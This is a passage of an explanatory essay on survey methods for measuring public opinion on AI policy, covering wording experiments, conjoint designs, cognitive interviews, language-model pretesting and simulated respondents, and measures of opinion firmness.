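YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, "at least for the wording tested". That is fair, but with only about 333 people per version, the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect. The letter raised support by 4 points, with a margin of error of about 7.5, so the true effect could be anything from a drop of 3 or 4 points to a rise of 11 or 12. Adding the critics lowered support by 1 point, with a similar margin.

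The biggest difference in YouGov's results was between two groups who read the same wording. Support for the original version was 69% in the first poll and 61% in the second, a gap that chance would rarely produce. YouGov had changed the surrounding questions. People in the first poll had just considered whether AI would overtake human intelligence, while those in the second had rated AI alongside eight other threats to humanity, including nuclear weapons and asteroids, which may have made AI seem less urgent. News about the letter may also have faded. The cause remains unknown because YouGov didn't randomise any of this, but even in a wording experiment, the rest of the survey can affect the percentages.

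Elsey and Moss suggest that their more neutral wording may explain why they found the lowest support. Offering a neutral answer must also have lowered it. But even among people who took a side, support for the pause was 67% in their survey and 75% in YouGov's balanced version, so the wording, the different panel or some other difference between the surveys also mattered. They found more support than opposition in every demographic group they examined, although opposition was about one and a half times as common among men as among women.

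Together, the polls are good evidence that more Americans supported a six-month pause than opposed it in April 2023. They don't show majority support for a government ban on training, because the letter called on researchers to stop and none of the questions said who would enforce a pause. Elsey and Moss found no clear difference between the parties on the pause, although Democrats were more supportive than others of a federal regulator. They suggest that people may have imagined companies pausing voluntarily.

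### When a missing detail changes the answer

A survey about AI systems that might have feelings found a much larger effect. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked American adults and published AI researchers to imagine working at a technology company ten years in the future. In this scenario, they had come to believe that the company's largest AI model had subjective experience, meaning that it could perceive the world and feel things such as pleasure or pain. The survey then asked whether they would support or oppose the project.

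One randomly chosen group got no further information. A second read that the company had no safeguards or norms to make negative or painful experiences less likely for the model, and the third read that it had safeguards.

| Respondents and version | People | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **American adults** | | | |
| Nothing about safeguards | 250 | 42% | 34% |
| No safeguards | 258 | 21% | 60% |
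| Safeguards | 260 | 48% | 30% |
| **AI researchers** | | | |
| Nothing about safeguards | 178 | 54% | 20% |
| No safeguards | 179 | 22% | 56% |
| Safeguards | 168 | 56% | 18% |

Mentioning the lack of safeguards cut support by 21 points among the public and by 32 among the researchers, so expertise did not prevent the wording from affecting answers. Mentioning that safeguards existed raised support slightly in both groups, but the rise could be due to chance. For the public, the margin of error on that rise is almost 9 points, so the true effect could also be as large as 15 points.

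Leaving out the detail produced answers close to those for the safest version of the project. Perhaps people who read nothing about safeguards assumed that a company would have some. They may also not have thought about the model's suffering until the question raised it. A poll that asks whether companies should be allowed to build more powerful models, without mentioning safety measures, could overstate support for building them without any.

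The two versions described different projects, so someone with a firm view about causing suffering should answer them differently. "Forbid" and "not allow", by contrast, describe the same policy. The drop in support shows that respondents read the question and cared about its content. It also adds meaning to the finding, from the same survey, that 85% of the public agreed that developers should begin implementing safeguards now. That statement is easy to agree with, but the experiment shows that at least one kind of safeguard makes a real difference to people's answers.

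### Giving people an argument first

Other researchers have kept the question the same and varied what people read before it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in late 2024. Respondents in the control group read nothing, and 64% of them wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The others read a three-paragraph statement in the style of a political speech. An optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, a pessimistic one predicted job losses and worse working conditions, and a balanced one combined the two.

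The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention by 2.6 points, and the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7. The balanced statement, which gave the case for both sides, raised it by 4 points. Survey designers therefore cannot assume that opposing arguments cancel out. The only way to check is to include a version without arguments, as YouGov did.

Battiston and colleagues also asked people to write down their reasons. The pessimistic statement made them 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses, nearly twice its effect on the demand for intervention. That fits Zaller's account, in which a message brings some considerations to mind but others still affect the answer. However, the optimistic politician also promised to promote AI and the pessimistic one to protect workers, so people may have reacted to these promises rather than to the forecasts.

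The same experiment shows that people may do little to act on an opinion they have just given. Almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three petitions on AI policy, but only about 3% then signed one on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points, although the balanced statement had increased demand for intervention.

Beliefs can also change far more than policy preferences do. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some people a short text about AI's energy use and others a text about how AI can save energy. On scales from −100 to 100, the negative text lowered people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by 29.4 points, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI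 companies by only 5.4. The positive text raised the belief by 20.5 points and lowered support for regulation by 4.2, though the change in support was not statistically significant.

Support for regulation averaged about 42 in the control group, so neither text brought the average close to opposition. Even the 5.4-point effect was only just significant in a one-sided test, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction. It would have narrowly missed the 5% level in the more common two-sided test.

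The positive text had a larger effect, of 15.4 points, on support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling. But it described energy savings in buildings, which is what the subsidy was for, while the negative text was about AI in general. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this mismatch may explain the uneven effects. They also varied whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message, which affected only one of the many outcomes, a preference for AI-enabled fridges.

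These effects on support for government action are small compared with the differences between the California polls. The two aren't directly comparable, because the experiments measured support for government action in general rather than for an unfamiliar bill. But it seems easier to change what people think a particular bill would do than to talk them out of wanting the government to act at all.

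### How a conjoint experiment works

A split-sample experiment usually changes one detail at a time, whereas a real policy combines many. A conjoint experiment describes whole policy packages and varies several features at once. Researchers call each feature an attribute and each of its possible values a level. They build each package, or profile, by randomly choosing a level for each attribute, then show respondents two profiles and ask which they prefer.

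A simple conjoint about the off switch could have two attributes. Either the company or a government agency would control the switch, and a mistaken shutdown would last either an hour or a week. That makes four possible profiles. Suppose that, against randomly chosen rivals, people picked them this often:

| | Mistake lasts an hour | Mistake lasts a week |
|---|---|---|
| Company controls the switch | 50% | 34% |
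| Agency controls the switch | 64% | 52% |

The usual way to summarise the results is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), which the political scientists Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced in 2014. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the average change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed. Moving control from the company to the agency adds 14 points when mistakes last an hour (64 − 50) and 18 when they last a week (52 − 34), so the AMCE of agency control is the average, 16 points. Lengthening mistakes from an hour to a week subtracts 16 points under company control and 12 under agency control, so the AMCE of a week-long mistake is −14 points.

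Researchers also report marginal means, which *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) describes as how favourably people view profiles with a given feature, ignoring all other features. The marginal mean is 58% for agency control and 42% for company control, again a difference of 16 points.

Asking about each feature separately would probably show only that people like agency control and dislike long shutdowns. The conjoint shows how they trade one for the other. Here they value agency control slightly more than avoiding a week's disruption, so they would accept the longer shutdowns to get it. Each person also judges many pairs, which gives the researcher more data than a single question would.

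However, the AMCE depends on which profiles the researcher shows. If most profiles in this example had week-long mistakes, the 18-point effect would get more weight than the 14-point one, and the AMCE of agency control would probably rise even though nobody's preferences had changed.

### Safety, innovation and who should make the rules

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to study preferences about AI regulation in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels, at least 2,000 in each country. Their profiles had three attributes with two levels each:

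- **Objective:** strengthening people's safety against AI harms, or strengthening technological innovation in AI.
- **Mode:** government authorities or technology firms would develop the regulation.
- **Level:** the regulation would apply nationally or internationally.

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare. They chose one proposal from each pair and rated both from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Before each set of three pairs, they read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in that area. The researchers randomised the order of the areas and registered their hypotheses in advance.

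Across all countries, a proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to win if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Every choice had one winner, so safety proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. The preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were much weaker, at about 3 points each. If the three effects add up, which Lundgren and Tallberg's tests broadly support, the most popular of the eight possible proposals would win about 59% of the time and the least popular about 41%.

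The preference for safety was similar in all three areas. People had no clear preference between government and firms for rules about AI at work, but they favoured government for policing and warfare. They favoured international rules most strongly for warfare. The results also varied by country:

| Country | Objective | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
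| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or expected it to affect them badly, cared more about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg had expected people on the left to favour government rules more than people on the right, but found no such difference. Respondents with high incomes, high education and managerial or professional jobs put less weight on safety and more on government control than others did.

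Before the conjoint, respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.3 out of 7. Acquiescence may have raised that figure. Their choices between proposals can't confirm that they supported regulation, because they had to pick one of two proposals for it. Their ratings of the proposals are better evidence of support, since even proposals with the less popular features averaged above the midpoint of 4. But most of these proposals described someone regulating AI for a purpose that sounds good.

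Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that there is a "systematic misalignment" between the main approaches to regulation and what citizens want. They write that the US approach, which puts innovation first, relies on the market and prefers national rules, is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. The experiment supports this on the objective of regulation and, less strongly, on who should develop the rules. It doesn't support it on the level of regulation, because Americans showed no clear preference between national and international rules. The attributes were also closer to goals than to governance mechanisms, so respondents could choose safety without having to accept a licence, a delay or a higher price.

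### What the average can hide

Many people in conjoint experiments do not pay close attention. In a demanding attention check, Lundgren and Tallberg told respondents to ignore the apparent question and tick two particular answers. About 39% failed, including 43% in the United States and 53% in India, the highest rate. The results were nearly the same among those who passed, though their preferences were slightly stronger, so the careless answers seem to have added noise without favouring one side.

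Respondents chose Proposal 1 in 56% of the pairs and Proposal 2 in 44%, whatever the proposals contained. Being listed first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by about 12 percentage points, as much as aiming at safety instead of innovation did. Because each feature appeared equally often in both positions, this doesn't bias the estimates of the features' effects. But it suggests that many people were nearly indifferent between the proposals, or didn't look at them for long.

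Some of the weaker preferences also changed as people went through the survey. The preference for government over firms was 4 points stronger in the second set of pairs than in the first, and about 3 points stronger in the third. If the overall average was about 3 points, the preference must have been less than 1 point in the first set. While answering, people may have formed a view on who should regulate AI, or settled on a simple rule for choosing. The preference for safety did not change significantly between sets.

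Random combinations can also be unrealistic. A larger conjoint might produce a worldwide ban that costs nothing and relies on companies to police themselves. Respondents who don't believe in a package may ignore it or imagine a more sensible one. Researchers can exclude impossible combinations. They can also use few attributes, as Lundgren and Tallberg did, but respondents then have to guess about costs and enforcement.

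A striking attribute can also draw attention away from the others. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) presents a theoretical model in which this salience effect makes the effect of one attribute depend on the others, even though the researcher varied them independently. In the off switch example, a week without hospital systems might worry people so much that they stop caring who controls the switch. The effect of agency control would then be smaller in the experiment than in a public debate where nobody mentioned long shutdowns.

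The AMCE can also hide disagreement. If agency control makes half the population 30 percentage points more likely to choose a package and the other half 30 points less likely, the AMCE is zero, the same as if nobody cared. It can even be negative when most people prefer the agency. Suppose agency control raises the chance of choosing a package by 5 points among the 60% of people who mildly prefer the agency, and lowers it by 20 points among the 40% who strongly prefer the company. The AMCE is then 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 20 = −5 points. An AMCE shouldn't be read as a vote share, because it combines how many people hold a preference with how strongly they hold it.

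Lundgren and Tallberg's combined results hide a division of this kind between countries. Overall, respondents preferred government to firms and international to national rules, but Brazilians leaned towards firms and Chinese respondents towards national rules. Breaking the results down by country reveals such differences, but not divisions within a group that the researcher didn't think to examine.

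It also leaves less data for each estimate, especially after heavy weighting. Some people in the Indian sample counted for more than 17 times as much as the average respondent, because the panel contained too few people with little education. By a standard formula, the 2,060 weighted interviews are only as precise as about 300 unweighted ones. Indians' preference between government and firms was significant without the weights but not with them. The same was true of their preference for safety, although according to the supplement it fell just short of significance with the weights. "No clear preference" in the table may therefore mean that Indians are divided or indifferent, or that the sample was too small to tell.

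### When wording makes no difference

The same ambiguity affects any experiment that finds no wording effect. Researchers can't use a p-value, the usual measure of significance, to distinguish good evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. One alternative is the Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means the results are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it has the kind of effect the researchers specified.

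Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Participants read seven or eight pages about either recommendation systems or the models behind chatbots. For example, some read that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands the mechanisms behind them. In the pooled data for both technologies, Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including views on losing control of AI and on the value of safety testing, and were inconclusive on the other.

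A null result means more if the experiment could have detected a change. Hou and colleagues therefore gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic AI risks. Afterwards, these readers had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The result on society is convincing because the question was the same before and after. The questions on safety testing differed, which may explain some of that change. There was no clear evidence that even these articles changed views on losing control of AI.

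A large experiment with a convincing null result wouldn't prove that people have settled opinions, because all the versions may share the same flaw. YouGov's three questions about a pause all proposed six months, limited the pause to "some kinds" of AI and left out who would enforce it. Support might be steady across those versions but fall sharply if the question proposed five years.

Opposite effects can also cancel out. For example, naming a politician in a question can raise support in one party and lower it in another, leaving total support unchanged. Comparing the versions within each party would reveal this, but only in a large enough sample.

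An experiment can find no wording effect even when respondents have no opinion at all. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, each version would get about 50% support whatever it said. YouGov's April poll, which found no clear wording effect on the pause question, suggests that totals can be steady when individual answers are not. Before the poll asked about the pause, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race, yet 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. At least 23% must have given inconsistent answers. Each respondent in a split-sample experiment sees only one version, so researchers have to interview people again to tell those with firm views from those who guess.

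## Testing questions before the survey

A split-sample experiment can show that two versions of a question get different answers, but not how respondents understood either version. Designers can find this out before the survey by testing a draft on experts and a few members of the public. Reusing questions that others have tested saves some of this work, but Dreksler and colleagues list the underuse of validated measures as one of the gaps in research on AI opinion.

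### Review by experts and by opponents

Technical experts check whether a question describes the policy correctly. For example, an expert could have told Bold Decision that a small startup would normally have no duties under SB 1047. Experts are less able to judge whether the public will understand a question, because they know its terms too well.

Specialists in questionnaire design look for faults such as vague terms, double-barrelled questions and overlapping answer options. Many use a checklist. With one of the most common, the Question Appraisal System (QAS-99), reviewers make 27 yes-or-no decisions about each question. *Survey question evaluation at scale* (Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison in which the QAS found more problems than either informal expert review or interviews with respondents. But a long list of problems may include many that don't matter.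 In other comparisons, expert review and interviews predicted problems in the actual survey better than checklists did.

There is no standard number of reviewers, but one is too few. Roberts and colleagues cite a study in which three people applied an extended QAS to ten questions. They usually agreed on whether a question had a problem, but agreed much less often on what the problem was.

People who disagree about the policy should also read the draft, to catch loaded descriptions and missing arguments. The main benefit may be credibility. The SB 1047 poll that AIPI wrote with Dean Ball got much the same result as AIPI's own July poll but was harder to dismiss.

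### Cognitive interviews

In a cognitive interview, a person answers a draft question and explains how they understood it and reached their answer. *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* calls this the most recommended way to check draft questions with the people they are meant for. These interviews catch misunderstandings that reviewers didn't expect.

*Bridging language barriers in developing valid health policy research tools* describes two interview techniques. In think-aloud interviews, people say what they are thinking as they answer. In probing, the interviewer asks specific questions about the answer. Thinking aloud gives the interviewer less influence, but some people find it hard. Probes can target a word suspected of causing problems, but a badly worded probe may suggest a problem the person never had.

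A round usually has 5 to 15 interviews. Suppose a share *p* of people would misread a question, and an interview with one of them reveals the misreading with probability *d*. The chance that *n* interviews reveal it at least once is:

> 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

If 10% of people misread a question and every interview with one of them reveals the problem, ten interviews have a 65% chance of finding it. If only half of those interviews reveal it, the chance falls to 40%, and reaching 90% would take 45 interviews. In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) used a model of this kind and found that larger samples kept revealing new problems.

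Real interviews show the same pattern. *The Effect of Sample Size on Cognitive Interview Findings* (2006) reports a study that drew samples of 5 to 50 from a pool of 90 interviews. The small samples missed many problems, including some serious ones, and even samples of 50 missed a few.

Researchers disagree about whether to count how often a problem occurs. *Assessing the application of non-pharmacological interventions for people with dementia*, a study that tested a questionnaire for nursing homes, contrasts two views. Floyd Fowler classifies a question as faulty if at least 15% of people have trouble with it, while Gordon Willis argues that counting interviews can't determine whether a question is faulty. Willis's view suits small rounds better, because under Fowler's rule a serious misreading that came up in only one of ten interviews wouldn't make the question faulty.

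Cognitive interviews take place in an artificial setting, and their results depend partly on the interviewer's judgement. Finding a misreading also doesn't prove that a new wording will work better. To check, a designer can interview more people about the revised question, or give the old and new versions to random halves of a sample.

### An illustration: audits of frontier models

The following example is invented, and nobody has tested either version on respondents. A designer starts with this draft:

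> Do you support or oppose mandatory third-party audits of frontier AI models?

A technical reviewer would probably ask what the auditor is supposed to examine. An auditor could test the model itself or, as under SB 1047, check whether the company is following the rules. Suppose the designer wants to ask about the company. Cognitive interviews could then look for misreadings such as these:

| Word | What people might think it means | Probe |
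|---|---|---|
| "frontier" | The newest version of any AI product; AI for guarding borders; experiments that nobody uses yet | "What kind of AI were you thinking of? Can you give me an example?" |
| "audit" | Accountants checking the company's books; a tax inspection | "Describe what would happen in one of these audits. What would the auditors look at?" |
| "mandatory" | The government does the audit itself; a company can't sell a model that fails | "Who would have to do what? What would happen if the auditors found a problem?" |

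Some Americans might also connect "third-party" with politics. The probes ask people to describe or give examples because asking "Do you know what 'frontier' means?" could encourage them to say yes out of politeness, even if they don't know.

If these misreadings came up, the designer could replace the terms with a description:

> A few companies build the world's most powerful AI models. Suppose a law made each of them pay an independent firm to check, once a year, whether the company was following its own written safety rules. The firm would publish its findings, but a bad report would not by itself stop the company from selling its models. Would you support or oppose this law? *Support; oppose; neither support nor oppose; not sure.*

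The revised version has over 60 words instead of 12, so hurried respondents may skip part of it. It also asks about only one kind of audit, and people who support that kind may not support others. A supporter of audits might complain that the sentence about bad reports makes the law sound weak, and an opponent might want the cost included. If the question is about an actual bill, the designer can use the bill's text to decide what to say about penalties.

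In a second round of interviews, people could explain the law in their own words. If someone says that a firm paid by the company won't be independent, they have understood the question and are giving a reason to oppose the law, so their answer isn't a reason to change the wording.

### The pilot

A pilot tests the whole questionnaire under realistic conditions. It catches faults that individual interviews can miss, such as software showing the wrong version of a question, a survey so long that people give up, or an item that nearly everyone answers the same way. *Practical Considerations in Sample Size Selection for Behavior Coding Pretests* (1995) quotes the survey researcher Seymour Sudman's advice that 20 to 50 cases are usually enough to find the major flaws, but notes that other experts' recommendations vary widely.

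These numbers are rules of thumb. A pilot with 50 people has a 92% chance of including at least one person affected by a fault that affects 5% of the population. But its margin of error for a percentage is about 14 points, so it can't show which of two wordings gets more support.

### Why people disagreed about extinction

These tests won't catch every misreading. The main survey can also include open-ended probes, which ask people to explain an answer in their own words. Because hundreds of respondents can answer them, probes can show how common a misreading or a reason for an answer is. Each probe should come after the question it concerns so that it can't affect the answer.

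Rethink Priorities used such a probe to follow up its survey on a 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety. The statement called for the world to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority "alongside" other risks to society, such as pandemics and nuclear war. In the original survey, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. For the follow-up, the researchers used Prolific to recruit 1,101 American adults who hadn't taken their earlier AI surveys. They asked participants whether they agreed with the statement, and then to explain briefly why.

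The researchers coded the comments of the 342 people who disagreed. One researcher sorted them into themes, and a second reviewed the results and coded the comments again. A comment could have several themes, but the coders counted only themes it explicitly mentioned. For example, they didn't code "AI is nothing to worry about" as a denial that AI would cause extinction.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of comments |
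|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36.0% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| AI will stay under human control | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The closed question had grouped people who rejected the risk with people who objected to its ranking. Since 7.9% mentioned both other priorities and the lack of an immediate threat, about half of the comments (36.0 + 21.6 − 7.9) gave at least one of these reasons. Neither reason implies that AI is harmless. Many people objected to the comparison with nuclear war or pandemics, and some who disagreed still wanted AI monitored or regulated, so it would be a mistake to treat the 26% as opponents of AI safety rules.

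The word "alongside" may have been part of the trouble. Rethink Priorities points out that people could take it to mean that AI is as important as the other risks, that it is in roughly the same class, or only that it belongs on the list. A few cognitive interviews might have revealed this ambiguity. A split-sample experiment, in which half the respondents see the comparison and half don't, would show how much it affects agreement.

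The comments also revealed assumptions that could affect answers to questions about governance mechanisms. One person who disagreed didn't see why someone couldn't simply shut off the computer running a dangerous AI. Such a person might support a law requiring an off switch because it sounds easy, or think the law unnecessary because they assume a switch already exists.

The 23.4% covers only people who disagreed with the statement and gave as a reason that AI won't cause extinction, so it is not the share of the public who think this. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, 13% put the chance of extinction from AI at zero, and about 30% put it between 0 and 4%. Someone could think the chance is 2% and still want the risk to be a global priority.

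Stated reasons are also imperfect evidence of why people gave an answer. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that people may invent a justification afterwards, and that they might still disagree if someone answered their objection. The sample wasn't weighted to match the population. The researchers also didn't formally code the comments of people who agreed, many of whom simply repeated that AI was risky. Some of them may have read the statement just as differently as the people who disagreed did.

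### Language models as reviewers and interviewers

Language models can now do some of this testing. In *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026), researchers planted faults in 20 questions and used seven items from the European Social Survey for comparison. The best method, which guided a model through a simulated cognitive interview, found 75% of the known problems and raised few false alarms. Testing a 20-item questionnaire took under an hour and cost a few dollars. The results depended heavily on the model and the instructions, and open-weight models were much worse at telling flawed questions from good ones.

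Roberts and colleagues had GPT-4, a model from 2023, apply the QAS to 118 draft questions written by graduate students. It flagged fewer problems than the students, who flagged fewer than an expert. It was especially likely to miss questions that could lead people to give a socially acceptable answer. Newer models may do better, but models and people seem to be good at finding different faults.

Language models can also interview real people. Second Raven used one to ask 500 Americans what they had pictured as "AI". With 500 interviews, a misreading held by 1% of people would have a 92% chance of coming up at least once, assuming that each interview with someone who held it had a 50% chance of revealing it.

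*Can AI interview?* (2026) reports a randomised comparison of a small language model with trained but non-expert human interviewers, using text chats with 41 university students. The model asked more than twice as many questions, and students wrote about 65% more in reply to it, although the interviews took about the same time. These results are encouraging, but longer answers don't necessarily reveal more misunderstandings, and the experiment didn't test whether the model was better at finding faults in survey questions.

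AI interviewers need testing too. For *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), research assistants pretended to be difficult respondents and checked the model's behaviour against a list of possible faults. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?*, a review by Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025), found that AI voice interviewers already outperform older automated telephone systems but still make transcription errors and ask follow-up questions of uneven quality.

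### Simulated respondents

Some researchers go further and simulate the respondents with a language model. The best evidence that this can help in choosing questions comes from Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*. They simulated each of 1,271 people who had answered a 2025 Baltimore survey, using the person's background and earlier answers. They published the simulated answers to 22 new questions before asking 1,161 real residents in 2026, so the model couldn't have memorised the results.

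The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. It also predicted which questions would divide city residents from suburban ones (0.88). It did not reliably predict which questions would get the most varied answers (0.31), and its answers varied too little overall. Individual predictions could be far off. For example, it predicted that 64% of people had opened their windows in the past day, but the real figure was 37.5%.

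The study didn't compare different wordings of the same question. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, came closer by simulating an experiment in which people saw news about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy and then rated government spending. With one model, Qwen, the simulated effects closely matched the human pattern across combinations of news and spending, with a correlation of 0.85, but they were far too large. The average effect on spending related to the news was 0.64 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 among real people. An improved method reduced the simulated effect to between 0.39 and 0.48. A designer who relied on such a simulation could reject a wording that would barely affect real respondents.

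In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) also found that models reproduced the direction of several effects seen in human participants but did not consistently match their size.

The evidence on answer formats is less clear. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models didn't show human response biases such as acquiescence, but did react to wording changes that don't affect people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier testing for adding phrases such as "wouldn't you agree", which can influence answers. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases* (2025) reports that models do have some human-like biases. Until researchers settle this, they can't rely on a simulation to show how much an agree/disagree format would inflate support.

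Changes to the instructions given to a model can also alter the results. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 models with a large American survey and found "severe issues" with sensitivity to the wording of prompts. If simulated answers differ between two versions of a question, the cause may be a difference that no human would notice.

Using several models offers little protection, because they often make the same errors. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), sixteen models predicted the results of 250 new poll questions. The best was about as accurate on average as a random sample of 49 people, which would have a margin of error of about 14 points. On a larger set of older questions, when the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second-best erred in the same direction 93% of the time. Errors common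 to both versions of a question could cancel out when a designer compares the versions, but the exaggerated effects of the simulated news would not.

Polling organisations disagree about whether to use simulations for pretesting. Gallup considers pretesting a possible use for them, while NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, argues that simulated answers are too unlike real ones to test new questions. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, its head of methods, says the center interviews only real people and warns that simulations stereotype groups and understate disagreement.

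Simulations may be least useful for finding misunderstandings about AI. Developers train language models on far more text about AI than most people read, so a simulated respondent is unlikely to think that "frontier" refers to a border or that an "audit" concerns taxes. The cognitive interviews should therefore include people who don't follow AI news.

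## Checking how firmly an opinion is held

A respondent can understand a well-tested question and still answer it differently a month later. Researchers look for several signs that an opinion is settled, but each can be wrong.

| Sign of a settled opinion | How to measure it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer later | Interview the same people again | Some remember their first answer and repeat it, while others have good reasons to change it |
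| Agreement across several questions | Ask about the same thing in different ways | People who agree with everything can look consistent |
| Certainty | Ask how likely people are to change their minds | Some people sound certain about everything |
| Knowledge | Set factual questions, or ask how much people feel they know | People can feel informed and be wrong |
| Resistance to a counter-argument | Give the case against a person's answer, then ask again | People may stick to an answer to seem consistent |
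| Willingness to accept a cost | State a price and ask again | Accepting an imaginary price costs nothing |
| Priority | Ask people to rank the issue against others | A person can hold a firm view on a minor issue |

### The mushiness index

In the early 1980s the American pollster Daniel Yankelovich combined several of these signs into a "mushiness index". His firm conducted polls for *Time* magazine, which paid for two years of research to develop the index, according to *Mushiness*, a MediaPost column by a former head of the firm. The research produced four questions, which asked whether an issue affected people personally, how much they felt they knew about it, whether they discussed it with others, and how strongly they held their view or how likely they were to change it.

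*Time* planned to mark how mushy each result was in its reports, but never did. Yankelovich later concluded that the idea clashed with journalists' wish for facts. In an interview with The Planning Report (2004), he also said gross contradictions were a sign of "raw opinion", the view of people who have spent ten minutes on a subject.

A version for AI could follow a question about licensing. This one is invented:

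> - How much would a licensing rule for the most powerful AI models affect you or your family?
> - How much do you feel you know about such rules?
> - How often do you talk about them with other people?
> - How likely are you to change your mind about them?

Suppose 60% of all respondents support licensing and 25% oppose it, but those with firm views split evenly. The majority then depends on people whose minds a campaign could probably change. If firm supporters instead outnumber firm opponents by more than two to one, the majority is much safer.

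The index measures how firmly people hold their opinions, not how good those opinions are. MediaPost points out that people who feel knowledgeable have firmer views whether or not their facts are correct. By that reasoning, views on AI should be getting firmer, because 68% of American adults told Gallup in June 2026 that they were very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier.

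In their seven-country survey, Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among people who knew more about AI, so more knowledge doesn't seem to turn people against regulation. If support had come mainly from people who didn't know what they were agreeing to, the opposite would be more likely.

### Averaging out the error

Measurement theory treats an answer as the sum of two parts:

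> answer = true position + error

The error is whatever part of an answer would differ if the interview were held on another day, because of a misread word, a passing mood or the consideration that happened to come to mind. A question's reliability is the share of the variation in people's answers that reflects real differences between them. With a reliability of 0.4, 40% of the variation is real and 60% is error. If nobody's true position changes between two interviews and the errors in them are unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability.

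Averaging several questions on the same subject makes some of the errors cancel. With five questions, the real variation stays at 0.4 while the error shrinks to a fifth of its size, 0.6/5 = 0.12. The average then has a reliability of 0.4/(0.4 + 0.12), or about 0.77. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the same result for any number of questions *k* with reliability *r*:

> reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

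For five questions, this is 2/2.6, again about 0.77. Two questions would give 0.57 and ten would give 0.87, so the first few added questions help most.

The formula assumes that all the questions measure the same thing and that their errors are unrelated. Real questions can be far from meeting these assumptions. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) reports on a 13-question scale of how critically people use AI tools. When participants answered it again two weeks later, the reliability of single questions ranged from 0.36 to 0.64. Even if all 13 had been as unreliable as the worst, the formula would predict a reliability of 0.88 for the total score, but it was 0.65. Perhaps the questions measured different habits, or a person's mood on the day affected all 13 answers in the same way.

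Acquiescence also affects many answers in the same way. If every statement in a scale favours regulation, someone who agrees with everything gets a high and very steady score. Reversing half the statements prevents this.

In the AI SHARE database, 65% of measures of AI opinion used a single question, so researchers had no set of answers to average. Dreksler and colleagues write that researchers have done little to test whether their measures are reliable. An unstable answer to one question about AI may therefore reflect a poor measure, an unsettled opinion or both.

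### What averaging did to Converse's argument

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, challenged Converse's conclusion that most people had no real opinion on many policies. They averaged each person's answers to several questions on a broad area of policy, and the resulting scores were far more stable over time than answers to single questions. Averaging could not have produced this if everyone had been guessing, because a person's average guess in one interview would not predict their average guess in the next. They concluded that stable opinions were widespread, at least on broad areas of policy, and that error in single questions had hidden them. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which applied a statistical model of measurement error to surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, also found surprisingly stable preferences.

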